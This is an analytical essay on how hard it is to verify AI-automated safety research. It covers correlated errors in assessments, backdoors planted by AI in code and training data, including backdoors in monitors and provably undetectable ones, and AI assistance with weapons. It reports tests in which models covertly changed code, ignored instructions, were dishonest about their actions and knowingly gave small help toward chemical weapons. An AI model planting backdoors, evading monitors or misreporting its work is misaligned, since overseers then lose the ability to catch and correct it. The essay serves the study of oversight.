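A team that wants a model to write better code can test it on coding problems, change the training and test it again. These tests measure something close to what the team wants. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will take harmful actions once it has the power to do so, but they can't give it that power to find out. They have to use indirect measurements, or proxies. They can ask the model questions that tempt it to lie, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or deliberately train a weaker model to have a flaw and see whether their methods detect it.

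Someone then has to decide what the results imply. Suppose a model answers 10,000 test questions honestly. Experienced researchers may still disagree about whether it would be honest about a security hole that it could use itself, because that is a matter of judgement. Unlike running the test, which is a crisp task, interpreting the results is a fuzzy one, and Bowkis and colleagues count it among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

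At an early stage of automation, people would still make most of these judgements, while agents would run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models. Even then, an agent searching for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and which results to present. Later, agents would invent new measures of alignment and write much of the safety assessment themselves, and people would review it roughly as a funding body reviews work it has paid for. Any flaw in an agent's new measure would affect every later study that uses the measure to improve a model.

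### Three studies with one flaw

A safety assessment combines many results, and it can be wrong even if every study in it reports its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose three studies each test whether a new model is dangerous. Each would wrongly clear a dangerous model with a probability of 0.1. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three would clear it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

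But the studies might all wrongly assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If every error comes from that assumption, the studies fail together, and the chance that all three would clear a dangerous model is 0.1, the same as for one study alone.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the shared assumption has a 0.05 probability of failing, which would make all three studies wrong, and their other errors are independent. Each study still has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, but the probability that all three are wrong is about 0.05, or about fifty times what it would be if the studies were independent.

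To see how this affects a safety assessment, suppose that before the studies the researchers put the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. Suppose also that a safe model always passes, and that the model passes all three studies.

| Source of the studies' errors | Chance that all three clear a dangerous model | Chance that the model is dangerous after three passes |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.001 | 0.025% |
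| About half from a shared flaw | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| All from a shared flaw | 0.1 | 2.4% |

A developer who assumes the studies are independent will estimate the risk at one in 4,000 when it may be one in 41. More studies of the same kind won't close the gap. The chance that ten studies all clear a dangerous model is one in ten billion if they are independent, but it stays at about one in 20 with the half-shared flaw.

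Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the same problem with ten papers that all depend on one theory of how AI agents behave. Errors can be correlated because the agents share training data and reward signals, because human reviewers share biases, or because the field shares its methods. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are harder to see and can change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't may fail at once. On a smaller scale, many claims in Anthropic's August report depend on the models' lack of covert capabilities. The report states this dependence openly, so readers can allow for it.

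An agent could select a few key papers for the assessment. People would then have fewer correlations to untangle, but they would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

### Why an AI's errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also use proxies and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot.

Training on human approval does not remove the errors that reviewers overlook. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones over a long project, and training removes 95 of the obvious ones. The agent now makes 15 errors instead of 110, so the research has improved. But two thirds of the remaining errors are subtle, up from one in eleven, and reviewers who see much cleaner work will be inclined to trust it more. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training could make errors harder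 and harder to spot.

Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer is unlikely to check for it. Once noticed, the mistake takes seconds to correct. Other leaks could be subtler, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues that people miss.

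Another reason is that a thousand copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots, whereas a thousand human researchers differ at least somewhat. A further reason is that agents can produce research faster than people can read it, which means more errors in total, more pressure on reviewers to hurry, and more ways for someone to combine papers.

Aligning a very capable AI may depend on arguments that no human can follow. Reviewers could test some of the consequences of such an argument, but they couldn't check the argument itself.

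These reasons are predictions about systems that do more of the research than today's systems do, and none comes with a measurement of how much harder the errors are to find. Some could turn out to matter little. For instance, an agent whose mistakes differ from a person's may also catch mistakes that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to test these predictions, such as having one team hide errors in a body of research while another team, with help from agents, tries to catch them.

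### When feedback comes too late

Science has often recovered from collective mistakes. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 gave strong evidence against it, and Einstein's special relativity removed the need for it in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show that experts can be wrong together and that repeated testing can correct them. They note that testing corrects errors less reliably in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

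The decisive test of a safety assessment may be to deploy the model. If the assessment was too optimistic, the developer finds out from the harm, whereas physicists were in no danger while they corrected their mistaken belief about the aether. Bowkis and colleagues credit this point to Griffin (2026), who calls tasks like safety assessment "unsafe to verify". This difficulty is separate from vague criteria, because even if everyone agreed on what counts as a takeover attempt and how to recognise one, it would still be reckless to test for one by giving the model the opportunity.

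Researchers get safe feedback on weaker models, which often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people clumsily. Methods that work on these models may still fail on one that deceives more skilfully. A developer that moves in small steps can reduce the gap between the models it has tested and the next one, but it can't be sure that nothing important changes in between.

### How well people and models judge research

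Experiments on peer review give some idea of how many errors a competent reader misses. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*). The 221 who responded commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor making reviewers sign their reports helped them find more.

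Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper. Some received training before the later papers, but it made little difference, and the average for the third paper was 3.0.

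At the detection rate in the first paper, a reviewer misses a given major error about 71% of the time. Three independent reviewers would all miss it about 36% of the time if every error were equally easy to spot. But some errors are harder to spot than others, so reviewers are likely to miss the same ones. Schroter's reviewers, for example, spotted a biased method of assigning patients to treatments more often than any other error.

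The readers were busy volunteers reviewing medical papers, and they couldn't rerun the studies. A team assessing a dangerous model could take weeks, inspect the code and repeat the experiments. The results therefore don't provide an error rate for safety research, but they show that several competent readers can miss most of a paper's major faults.

Models have not yet shown that they can judge safety research proposals as well as humans can. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% score is about ten points either way. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a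 third below it.

TASTE measures agreement with experts about which ideas look promising, not the ability to find mistakes in a finished study. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that human judgement has systematic flaws, agreement with experts isn't the right target. But a developer that plans to let models steer safety research, or decide which results matter most, needs those models to have the kind of judgement TASTE is meant to measure.

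### Whether good evaluation is possible

Leike has long been more hopeful. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, and that this is also true of research, since a reviewer spends hours on a paper that took months to produce. If so, people could get useful alignment research out of AI systems without being able to do all of it themselves.

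The peer-review experiments don't refute this, since finding two faults in eight may still be easier than writing the paper, but they cast doubt on whether the easier evaluation is good enough. Correlated errors raise a further difficulty, because Leike's argument is most convincing for one piece of work at a time. In the example of the three studies, a reviewer could judge each study's reliability perfectly and still understate the combined risk a hundredfold. Leike's later proposal to monitor models with equally able models faces the same problem if the monitor shares the blind spots of the model it watches. Using monitors from different developers, or methods that depend on different assumptions, would help only to the extent that their errors differ.

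Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes empirical research from conceptual research. Empirical research includes experiments on how models behave and how well oversight methods work, while conceptual research includes arguments about which dangers to expect and what would count as adequate evidence of safety. Carlsmith thinks people have a good chance of evaluating the empirical part because they can use methods established in other sciences, such as inspecting the data, repeating the experiment and checking whether the finding predicts new results. Automated empirical work could then improve people's ability to judge the conceptual part, for example by testing oversight methods on questions whose answers are already known.

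Bowkis and colleagues would accept much of this but would object that an experiment can be sound and repeatable and still leave open what it implies about a more capable model. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of a safety assessment consists of experimental results and how much consists of inferences from them. Carlsmith's optimism looks justified where a single experiment could settle the matter. But an assessment that has to weigh hundreds of partial results depends mostly on inferences, which people can't check by repeating an experiment.

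Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to make agents more reliable at this. The first is to train them on related tasks that people can grade, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before it designs new ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict the wrong thing, and nobody can directly measure how well it does on the real task.

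The alternative is scalable oversight, or methods that let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue over a claim until the dispute narrows to a point small enough for a person to decide. Debate works best when the conclusion follows strictly from these small points. In a safety assessment, the points are probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no good way to combine them. Some of the points also remain matters of judgement, such as how far results from an experiment on a deliberately flawed model apply to a real one.

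Researchers can test both ideas without risk by choosing questions that an expert can answer and a non-expert can't, giving the non-expert help from an AI, and checking whether the non-expert's answers improve. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments like this. A good result would show that the method helps people answer questions beyond their own ability, although no expert can answer the hardest questions about very capable AI.

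### Which failure the harm depends on

Harm from sabotaged research depends on verification failure, since a scheming agent already knows that its developer wants an accurate assessment.

Honest error mostly gives the same result as sabotage. Whether Agent N+1 is scheming is a matter of fact, and an assessment that gets it wrong is bad by the developer's existing standard.

An agent can produce misleading research because it misreads a request. Suppose a developer asks for "a safety case for Agent N+1" and wants a fair estimate of the risk, but the agent thinks the developer wants the strongest argument that the model is safe, so it leaves out unfavorable results. If the reviewers don't notice the omission, the harm depends on both the agent's misreading and the reviewers' failure to catch it.

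Some judgements in a safety assessment have no settled standard. Anthropic's ratings moved between "low" and "very low" partly because the company grew less sure of arguments it still thought probably held. METR could agree that the risk was low and still find it plausible that the models had crossed a warning threshold. Reviewers can check an assessment for factual errors, but they can't check it against a limit on risk or uncertainty that the developer hasn't set.

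A developer may also not have settled what counts as "misaligned". In the August report, Anthropic counts a model's reasoning as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or inconsistent with the principles the company has written for its models. thezvi mostly likes the definition but objects that breaking a law can sometimes be justified. Suppose a model breaks a minor law to prevent a serious accident. Two researchers who know everything about its reasoning may still disagree about whether the assessment should include the episode as a warning sign. If the developer has never considered the question, its intent is unformed, so an agent that leaves the episode out has neither misread the developer's goal nor made an error that reviewers failed to catch.

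## Hidden backdoors in software and AI models

Developers may disagree about what makes an AI model misaligned, but nobody who orders software for a bank or a power grid wants it to contain a backdoor. That goal is clear but hard to check. A tester can prove that a program has a backdoor with one working example, but can prove that it has none only by ruling out every condition that might activate one.

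### Searching for a trigger

The condition that activates a backdoor is its trigger. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit input, and exactly one of the 2^64 possible inputs (about 1.8 × 10^19) is the trigger. A tester who tries a trillion inputs at random finds it with a probability of about

10^12 / 2^64 ≈ 5.4 × 10^-8,

or 5 in 100 million. A trillion clean results are therefore almost no evidence of safety. A tester who began by putting the chance of such a backdoor at 10% should now put it at 9.9999995%.

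A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words can receive about 10^47 different ten-word phrases, and any of them could be the trigger for a hidden backdoor.

Common triggers are much easier to find. If one input in a million activates the backdoor, a million random tests have a 63% chance of hitting a trigger, and ten million will almost certainly hit one. An attacker who can send the program any input can use a very rare trigger. But an attacker who has to wait for the trigger to come up in ordinary use needs a more common one, which realistic tests are more likely to hit.

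### From a coding task to a later attack

A backdoor in AI-written code can lead to harm in five steps:

1. A developer asks an AI agent to write or change part of a program.
2. The agent's code does the job but also contains a hidden way in.
3. The code passes review and testing.
4. The developer deploys it.
5. Someone who knows about the hidden way in, or a later AI model that finds it, uses it to get past the security of the system.

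Anthropic is most concerned about this happening inside an AI company. Its *2025 pilot risk report* listed two such pathways, one through code and one through training data. In the code pathway, a model plants flaws that its successors will find easily and people will not. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) rated this as requiring few harmful actions, but very difficult ones. The flaw has to give a successor much more access than the software's existing flaws do. It also has to be easier for the successor to notice than for people, but a successor far more capable than people could probably break in without the planted flaw.

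A backdoor does no harm until someone uses it, so Anthropic assesses how much it would raise the risk of a later catastrophe. In its February risk report, Anthropic gave priority to cases that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, half or more. An increase of half would raise a 2% likelihood to 3%.

Anthropic named three moderate protections against code backdoors: the model's apparent lack of motive to plant them, code monitoring and review, and ordinary security measures such as limits on network traffic. The security measures can help even if nobody finds the backdoor, because they may still stop an intruder from moving data out.

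In its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought that if the model introduced a vulnerability, it would most likely do so to get around a technical obstacle in another task. The model occasionally ignored instructions for that reason. In fewer than two completions per million, it was also dishonest about its actions or tried to make them harder to notice. Anthropic had no evidence that the model would hide a vulnerability from reviewers. But on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes simulations in which leading models covertly changed code. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but because the situations were contrived and high-stakes, they don't measure how often models do so at work.

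### Who writes the code and who reads it

AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By October, Claude was writing 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI was writing roughly 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers still had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The companies may count AI-written code differently.

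In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers spent as many hours reading code as before, each line would get an eighth as much reading time.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of this pressure across 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Reviewers were evidently still finding problems, but review had become a bottleneck, which gives firms a reason to cut it short.

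Anthropic has responded by having Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is an improvement, since people had missed all of those bugs. But the bugs were presumably accidental, and a model planting a backdoor could choose flaws that a copy of itself would miss.

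### Backdoors in training data

An AI model that helps produce training data could put a backdoor into its successor by adding examples that teach the successor to behave differently under some condition. The developer would train on these examples without noticing them, and the successor would behave well in tests until the condition arose.

Anthropic expects such a model to find it hard to include enough poisoned examples to change the successor's behaviour while making each one look innocent and keeping suspicious ones too few to prompt an investigation. Anthropic notes in the April update that the trigger is also hard to choose, because it must not come up in alignment tests but must either occur naturally once the successor is in use or serve as a secret signal between AI systems.

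Anthropic became less confident in its defences between February and April. It downgraded the model's apparent lack of motive from a strong protection to a moderate one, and its own review of training data from moderate to weak. Automatic filters cover much of the data but not all, and the company is usually less strict in reviewing data used to train its monitors. A backdoor in a monitor would be especially useful to a saboteur because it could hide other sabotage. Anthropic also expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch" in its alignment assessment, but thinks including real internal work in the assessment reduces the risk considerably.

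Anthropic's August report treats deliberately engineered misalignment as a separate source of risk. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic argues that a capable backdoor would be hard to insert undetected and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe this way. The post finds this reasoning unsatisfying. The difficulty argument looks stronger than the motive argument, since people have already spent years planting a backdoor in widely used software.

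### Two lessons from ordinary software

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why reading a program's source code is not enough to rule out a backdoor. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson showed that a tampered compiler could add a backdoor to a program whose source code was clean. It could also add the tampering to later versions of the compiler, even if their source code was clean too.

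David Wheeler showed how to detect tampering in a compiler by using a second, independent compiler and comparing the results. This works unless someone has tampered with both compilers in the same way. AI models also inherit faults from the systems that helped make them, but they are harder to check this way. Two training runs usually produce different models even when no one has interfered, so a difference doesn't prove tampering.

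In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most Linux systems. He had noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, and he traced the delay to the backdoor. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after contributing to the project for more than two years and becoming one of its maintainers. Part of the backdoor was present only in the packaged release, so people who read the public source code could not have seen all of it. It had already reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few of the stable versions that most organisations run.

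The XZ backdoor ran only commands signed with the attacker's secret key, so random tests would not have activated it. Freund found it only because he investigated a half-second delay that it caused. If the attacker's code had been faster, or if Freund had ignored the delay, the backdoor might have spread much further.

A person planted this backdoor, and Jia Tan needed years to gain the trust that a coding agent often has from its first day. But companies can monitor their agents far more closely than a volunteer project could monitor its contributors.

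### When a backdoor is provably undetectable

Freund had a side effect to investigate, but a backdoor may not have one that anyone can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that certain backdoors in machine learning models are undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor much better than guessing. An inspector with unlimited time could still tell them apart.

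The first proof concerns an inspector who can send inputs to the model and see its answers but can't look inside. An attacker can take any model and add a hidden check for a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature, though anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so the inspector would have to forge a signature to find a difference. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

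The second proof covers an inspector who can see the whole finished model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as well as the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. This proof applies to a family of fairly simple methods that learn from randomly chosen features of the data. Its main version assumes that continuous learning with errors is hard, which is roughly the problem of telling random points from points with a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction. Another version assumes that a different pattern-finding problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard. Neither version covers the way companies train large language models, so backdoors in those models might always leave detectable traces.

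Poisoned data gives an attacker less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. Suppose an attacker labels examples according to a secret rule for recognising triggers, and the trained model follows that rule with at most 5% error on both triggers and ordinary inputs. Anyone with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same training procedure and expect to recover the rule about as accurately. The attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to teach the model a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

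Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

Kaneko's result gives developers only limited reassurance. They would need examples of triggers, which they may not have until after the first attack, and the result concerns reconstructing the rule rather than detecting a backdoor. It also doesn't cover an attacker who tailors the training inputs to the secret rule, tampers with the random numbers or edits the weights directly. An AI model that writes both the training examples and the training code might be able to do all three.

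### The theorem after the results of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted several long-standing assumptions about which problems are hard, but not the assumptions behind the backdoor proofs. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes the most dramatic result, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The new algorithms are faster than that but do not run in polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient algorithm. The backdoor proofs require only that polynomial-time attacks fail, so their assumptions can still be true.

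Faster algorithms for 3-SAT may not help much in practice either. To forge a signature with one, an attacker has to turn the whole signature check into a logic problem, with a variable for nearly every step. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes n = 100,000 variables and the algorithm takes 2^(n / log₂ n) steps. That is about 2^6,000 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every 128-bit key. A better algorithm of the same kind could still make longer keys necessary.

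The other results matter less here. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) gives faster algorithms for two problems that computers could already solve in polynomial time. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and the proofs of it show that a certain computation is hard, but not that one-way functions exist. A proof that P = NP would rule out one-way functions and therefore the assumption about signatures. Whether P = NP was still an open question in early December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026).

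Advances in cryptography could have a more direct effect. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found, so outsiders can't yet tell whether these affect the proofs. If one signature scheme were broken, an attacker could use another to build the first kind of backdoor. The second kind is more vulnerable because it depends on particular problems. An efficient algorithm for continuous learning with errors would defeat its main version.

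### Better searches and proofs

Defenders are also getting better at finding flaws. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. The company says the main difficulty now is fixing them quickly enough. We can't tell from this number how many vulnerabilities remain, or how many of those someone hid on purpose. But better searching does make sabotage harder, because a backdoor has to go undetected in every search until someone uses it. Anthropic expects defences against poisoned data to improve too, as researchers get better at comparing the internals of two models and tracing behaviour back to training examples.

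A machine-checked proof can cover every input at once, which no search can do. For instance, a proof can establish that Pezzè and Young's function for adding two 32-bit numbers gives the right answer for all 2^64 pairs without trying each one. Engineers have also proved properties of much larger programs. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system met their specification. The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but later work extended it to the machine code, which answers Thompson's worry for that program.

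A proof guarantees only the properties that someone wrote down. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a login program accepts every registered password. A program that also accepts a secret master password has that property, so the proof succeeds and the backdoor stays. The developer should also have required the program to reject all other passwords. Even then, the program could secretly send registered passwords to an attacker. Both omissions are in the specification, so checking the proof more carefully would not reveal them.

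*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose designers had proved them correct. The bugs were in the specifications, the proof tools and the unproved code around the systems.

The absence of backdoors is even harder to define precisely for an AI model than for most software. A login program should never accept an unregistered password, but a useful model changes its behaviour in response to many conditions, most of them harmless. Even "deliberately planted" is vague. thezvi points out that people constantly try to influence AI models by what they publish online, and that ordinary campaigns to promote a product shouldn't count as engineered misalignment.

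### How far this is verification failure

Harm from a deliberately planted backdoor depends on verification failure, because a perfect check would reveal the backdoor before the developer deployed the code or the model. Understanding the request better wouldn't prevent the harm, since an agent that hides a backdoor already knows that the developer doesn't want it. The same is true of a vulnerability that an agent knowingly leaves behind to get around an obstacle.

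An incomplete specification can change which failure the harm depends on. Suppose the agent adds the master password because it thinks the developer wants support staff to be able to unlock accounts, and an intruder later discovers it. Either a correct reading of the developer's wishes or a perfect check against them would have prevented the harm, so the harm depends on both intent misunderstanding and verification failure. If the check covers only the written requirement to accept every registered password, the program passes, and the harm depends on intent misunderstanding alone. If the agent knew that nobody wanted a master password and exploited the gap in the specification, only a check against the developer's real wishes would have helped, so the harm again depends on verification failure.

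Some attacks through software flaws involve neither failure. If a company knows about a vulnerability and hasn't fixed it, its checks have worked. Someone who asks an AI to write a backdoor for an attack gets what they asked for, so the AI hasn't misread their goal, and the attack is misuse. However, people who later install the software without noticing the backdoor do suffer a verification failure.

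Developers may need a different remedy even where a perfect check would prevent the harm. If Goldwasser and colleagues' assumptions hold, no efficient inspection of the finished model can reveal their second kind of backdoor. But that attack requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training, so a developer could block it by taking those numbers from a source the attacker can't influence.

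## Weapon design with AI help

A person who asks an AI to write a backdoor for an attack gets what they wanted if the backdoor works. The same is true of someone who asks for help with a chemical or biological weapon, which could kill far more people. The harm occurs if the AI helps, someone makes the weapon, and someone uses it or lets it escape. Whether the harm depends on an undetected bad output, a misread goal, or neither varies with what the AI knew about the purpose of the request and who could have noticed the danger.

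### When the AI knows what it is helping with

If someone openly asks an AI for a weapon and it designs one that works, the mistake was the decision to help that person. As with other misuse, the harm does not require the AI to misunderstand the request or anyone to miss an error in its output.

Developers use several layers of safeguards to keep AI from helping people design weapons. They train the model to refuse, add classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers), and limit who can use their most capable models.

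Refusals aren't fully reliable. Anthropic said in its sabotage report of 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some tests where the model operated a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. Because they did so knowingly, a better understanding of the user would not fix the problem. These were tests, so they show that the models can do this but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

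The help also has to be good enough to matter. In its February risk report, Anthropic describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided that a score 2.8 times as high would call for stronger safeguards. That corresponds to 70%, which is within the trial's 13-point margin of error, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Even with Claude's help, every participant ran into critical failures.

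Here, verification failure protects the public, because a novice who can't tell that a plan is flawed will probably waste their time on it. If AI work becomes more reliable, or users get better at checking it, honest users benefit but this protection weakens. It may already be weaker than it was with Opus 4, which dates from 2025. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the newer Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

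Researchers disagree about how much a good plan helps someone make a weapon, partly because the work may take tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn from practice and can't get from instructions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work, but biological weapons may demand other skills.

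*International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), is the broadest official assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. It found that AI systems can lower barriers to developing weapons by producing laboratory instructions and helping to troubleshoot experiments. But there is substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real risk, given the practical obstacles, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). Better evidence is hard to collect. The report warns that researchers who study AI help with weapons, or publish what they find, could inadvertently break national security laws or treaties (ASIS International, 2026).

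### Eleven months without classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. The company disclosed this in its August risk report, as The Next Web reported. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a record of what the classifiers would have caught.

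Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search what people had written during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes.

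This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts, because staff probably never saw anything it missed. A real attempt would also be hardest to recognise among the red-teaming transcripts, most of which staff didn't read. Anthropic also argues that most of the conversations were short. It believes that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). thezvi objects that someone stuck on one problem may need only one answer. Anthropic's argument is more convincing for novices, who need help with almost everything, than for trained people who lack one piece.

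In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It has since corrected that rating to "low". It also now considers it more likely that there are similar problems it hasn't found.

The gap came from a human mistake in setting up a safeguard. The classifier wasn't running, so it couldn't have misclassified anyone's purpose, and no AI output had deceived a reviewer. For eleven months, Anthropic in effect relied on its vendors and the model's own refusals to control who got help.

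### How likely a new weapon is

Anthropic assesses new weapons separately from known ones, because even a well-resourced group might need AI to create something unprecedented. It rated this risk "low" in both reports, with substantial uncertainty, but its reasoning changed. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give such groups meaningful help, but by August it thought its models might. In May, it had revised the threshold that triggers stronger precautions, from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, as The Next Web reported. Its models may well have met the old threshold, but Anthropic says they don't meet the new one.

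The August report also puts numbers on the danger, which thezvi sets out. Anthropic gives each potential attacker a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt. It gives each attempt a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and each successful weapon a 5–20% chance of deliberate or accidental release per decade. For one attacker, the lowest and highest products are

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000, and

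0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

The overall estimates run from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. They are ten times the estimates for a single attacker, as expected with about ten potential attackers.

thezvi considers the inputs too low, especially the chance of release, since dangerous material has escaped by accident before. The inputs are judgements, and the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 400, so the calculation mostly shows how little anyone knows. Still, a 2% chance per decade of something much worse than COVID-19 would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it.

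An accidental release causes harm that even the person who ordered the weapon didn't want. But the AI may have understood the order correctly and designed exactly what it called for. If the weapon then escapes because a laboratory failed to contain it, the harm doesn't depend on an undetected bad output or a misread goal.

### When the requester hides the purpose

Suppose instead that someone presents weapons work as vaccine research. The AI understands the stated goal and answers the scientific questions correctly, but it misjudges what its help is for. An AI that knew the purpose and was willing to refuse would have prevented the harm. The requester's own check of the answers would find nothing wrong. By the two-question test, the harm depends on the AI misunderstanding the requester's intent.

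But this misunderstanding is unusual because the requester wants it to continue. Someone hiding a weapons programme will lie again if the agent asks a clarifying question, whereas the manager with the full shared drive would gladly explain what "old" means.

Actual cases are less clear-cut. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could support either medicine or weapons. In one, a researcher was redesigning toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Such vagueness could be meant to conceal a weapon or only to protect unpublished work. Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

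Scientists who work on weapons sometimes don't know that they are doing so. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If such a researcher asked an AI for help, the AI could understand the researcher's wishes perfectly and still find nothing worse than an interest in defence, because the intent to build weapons lies with somebody further up the organisation.

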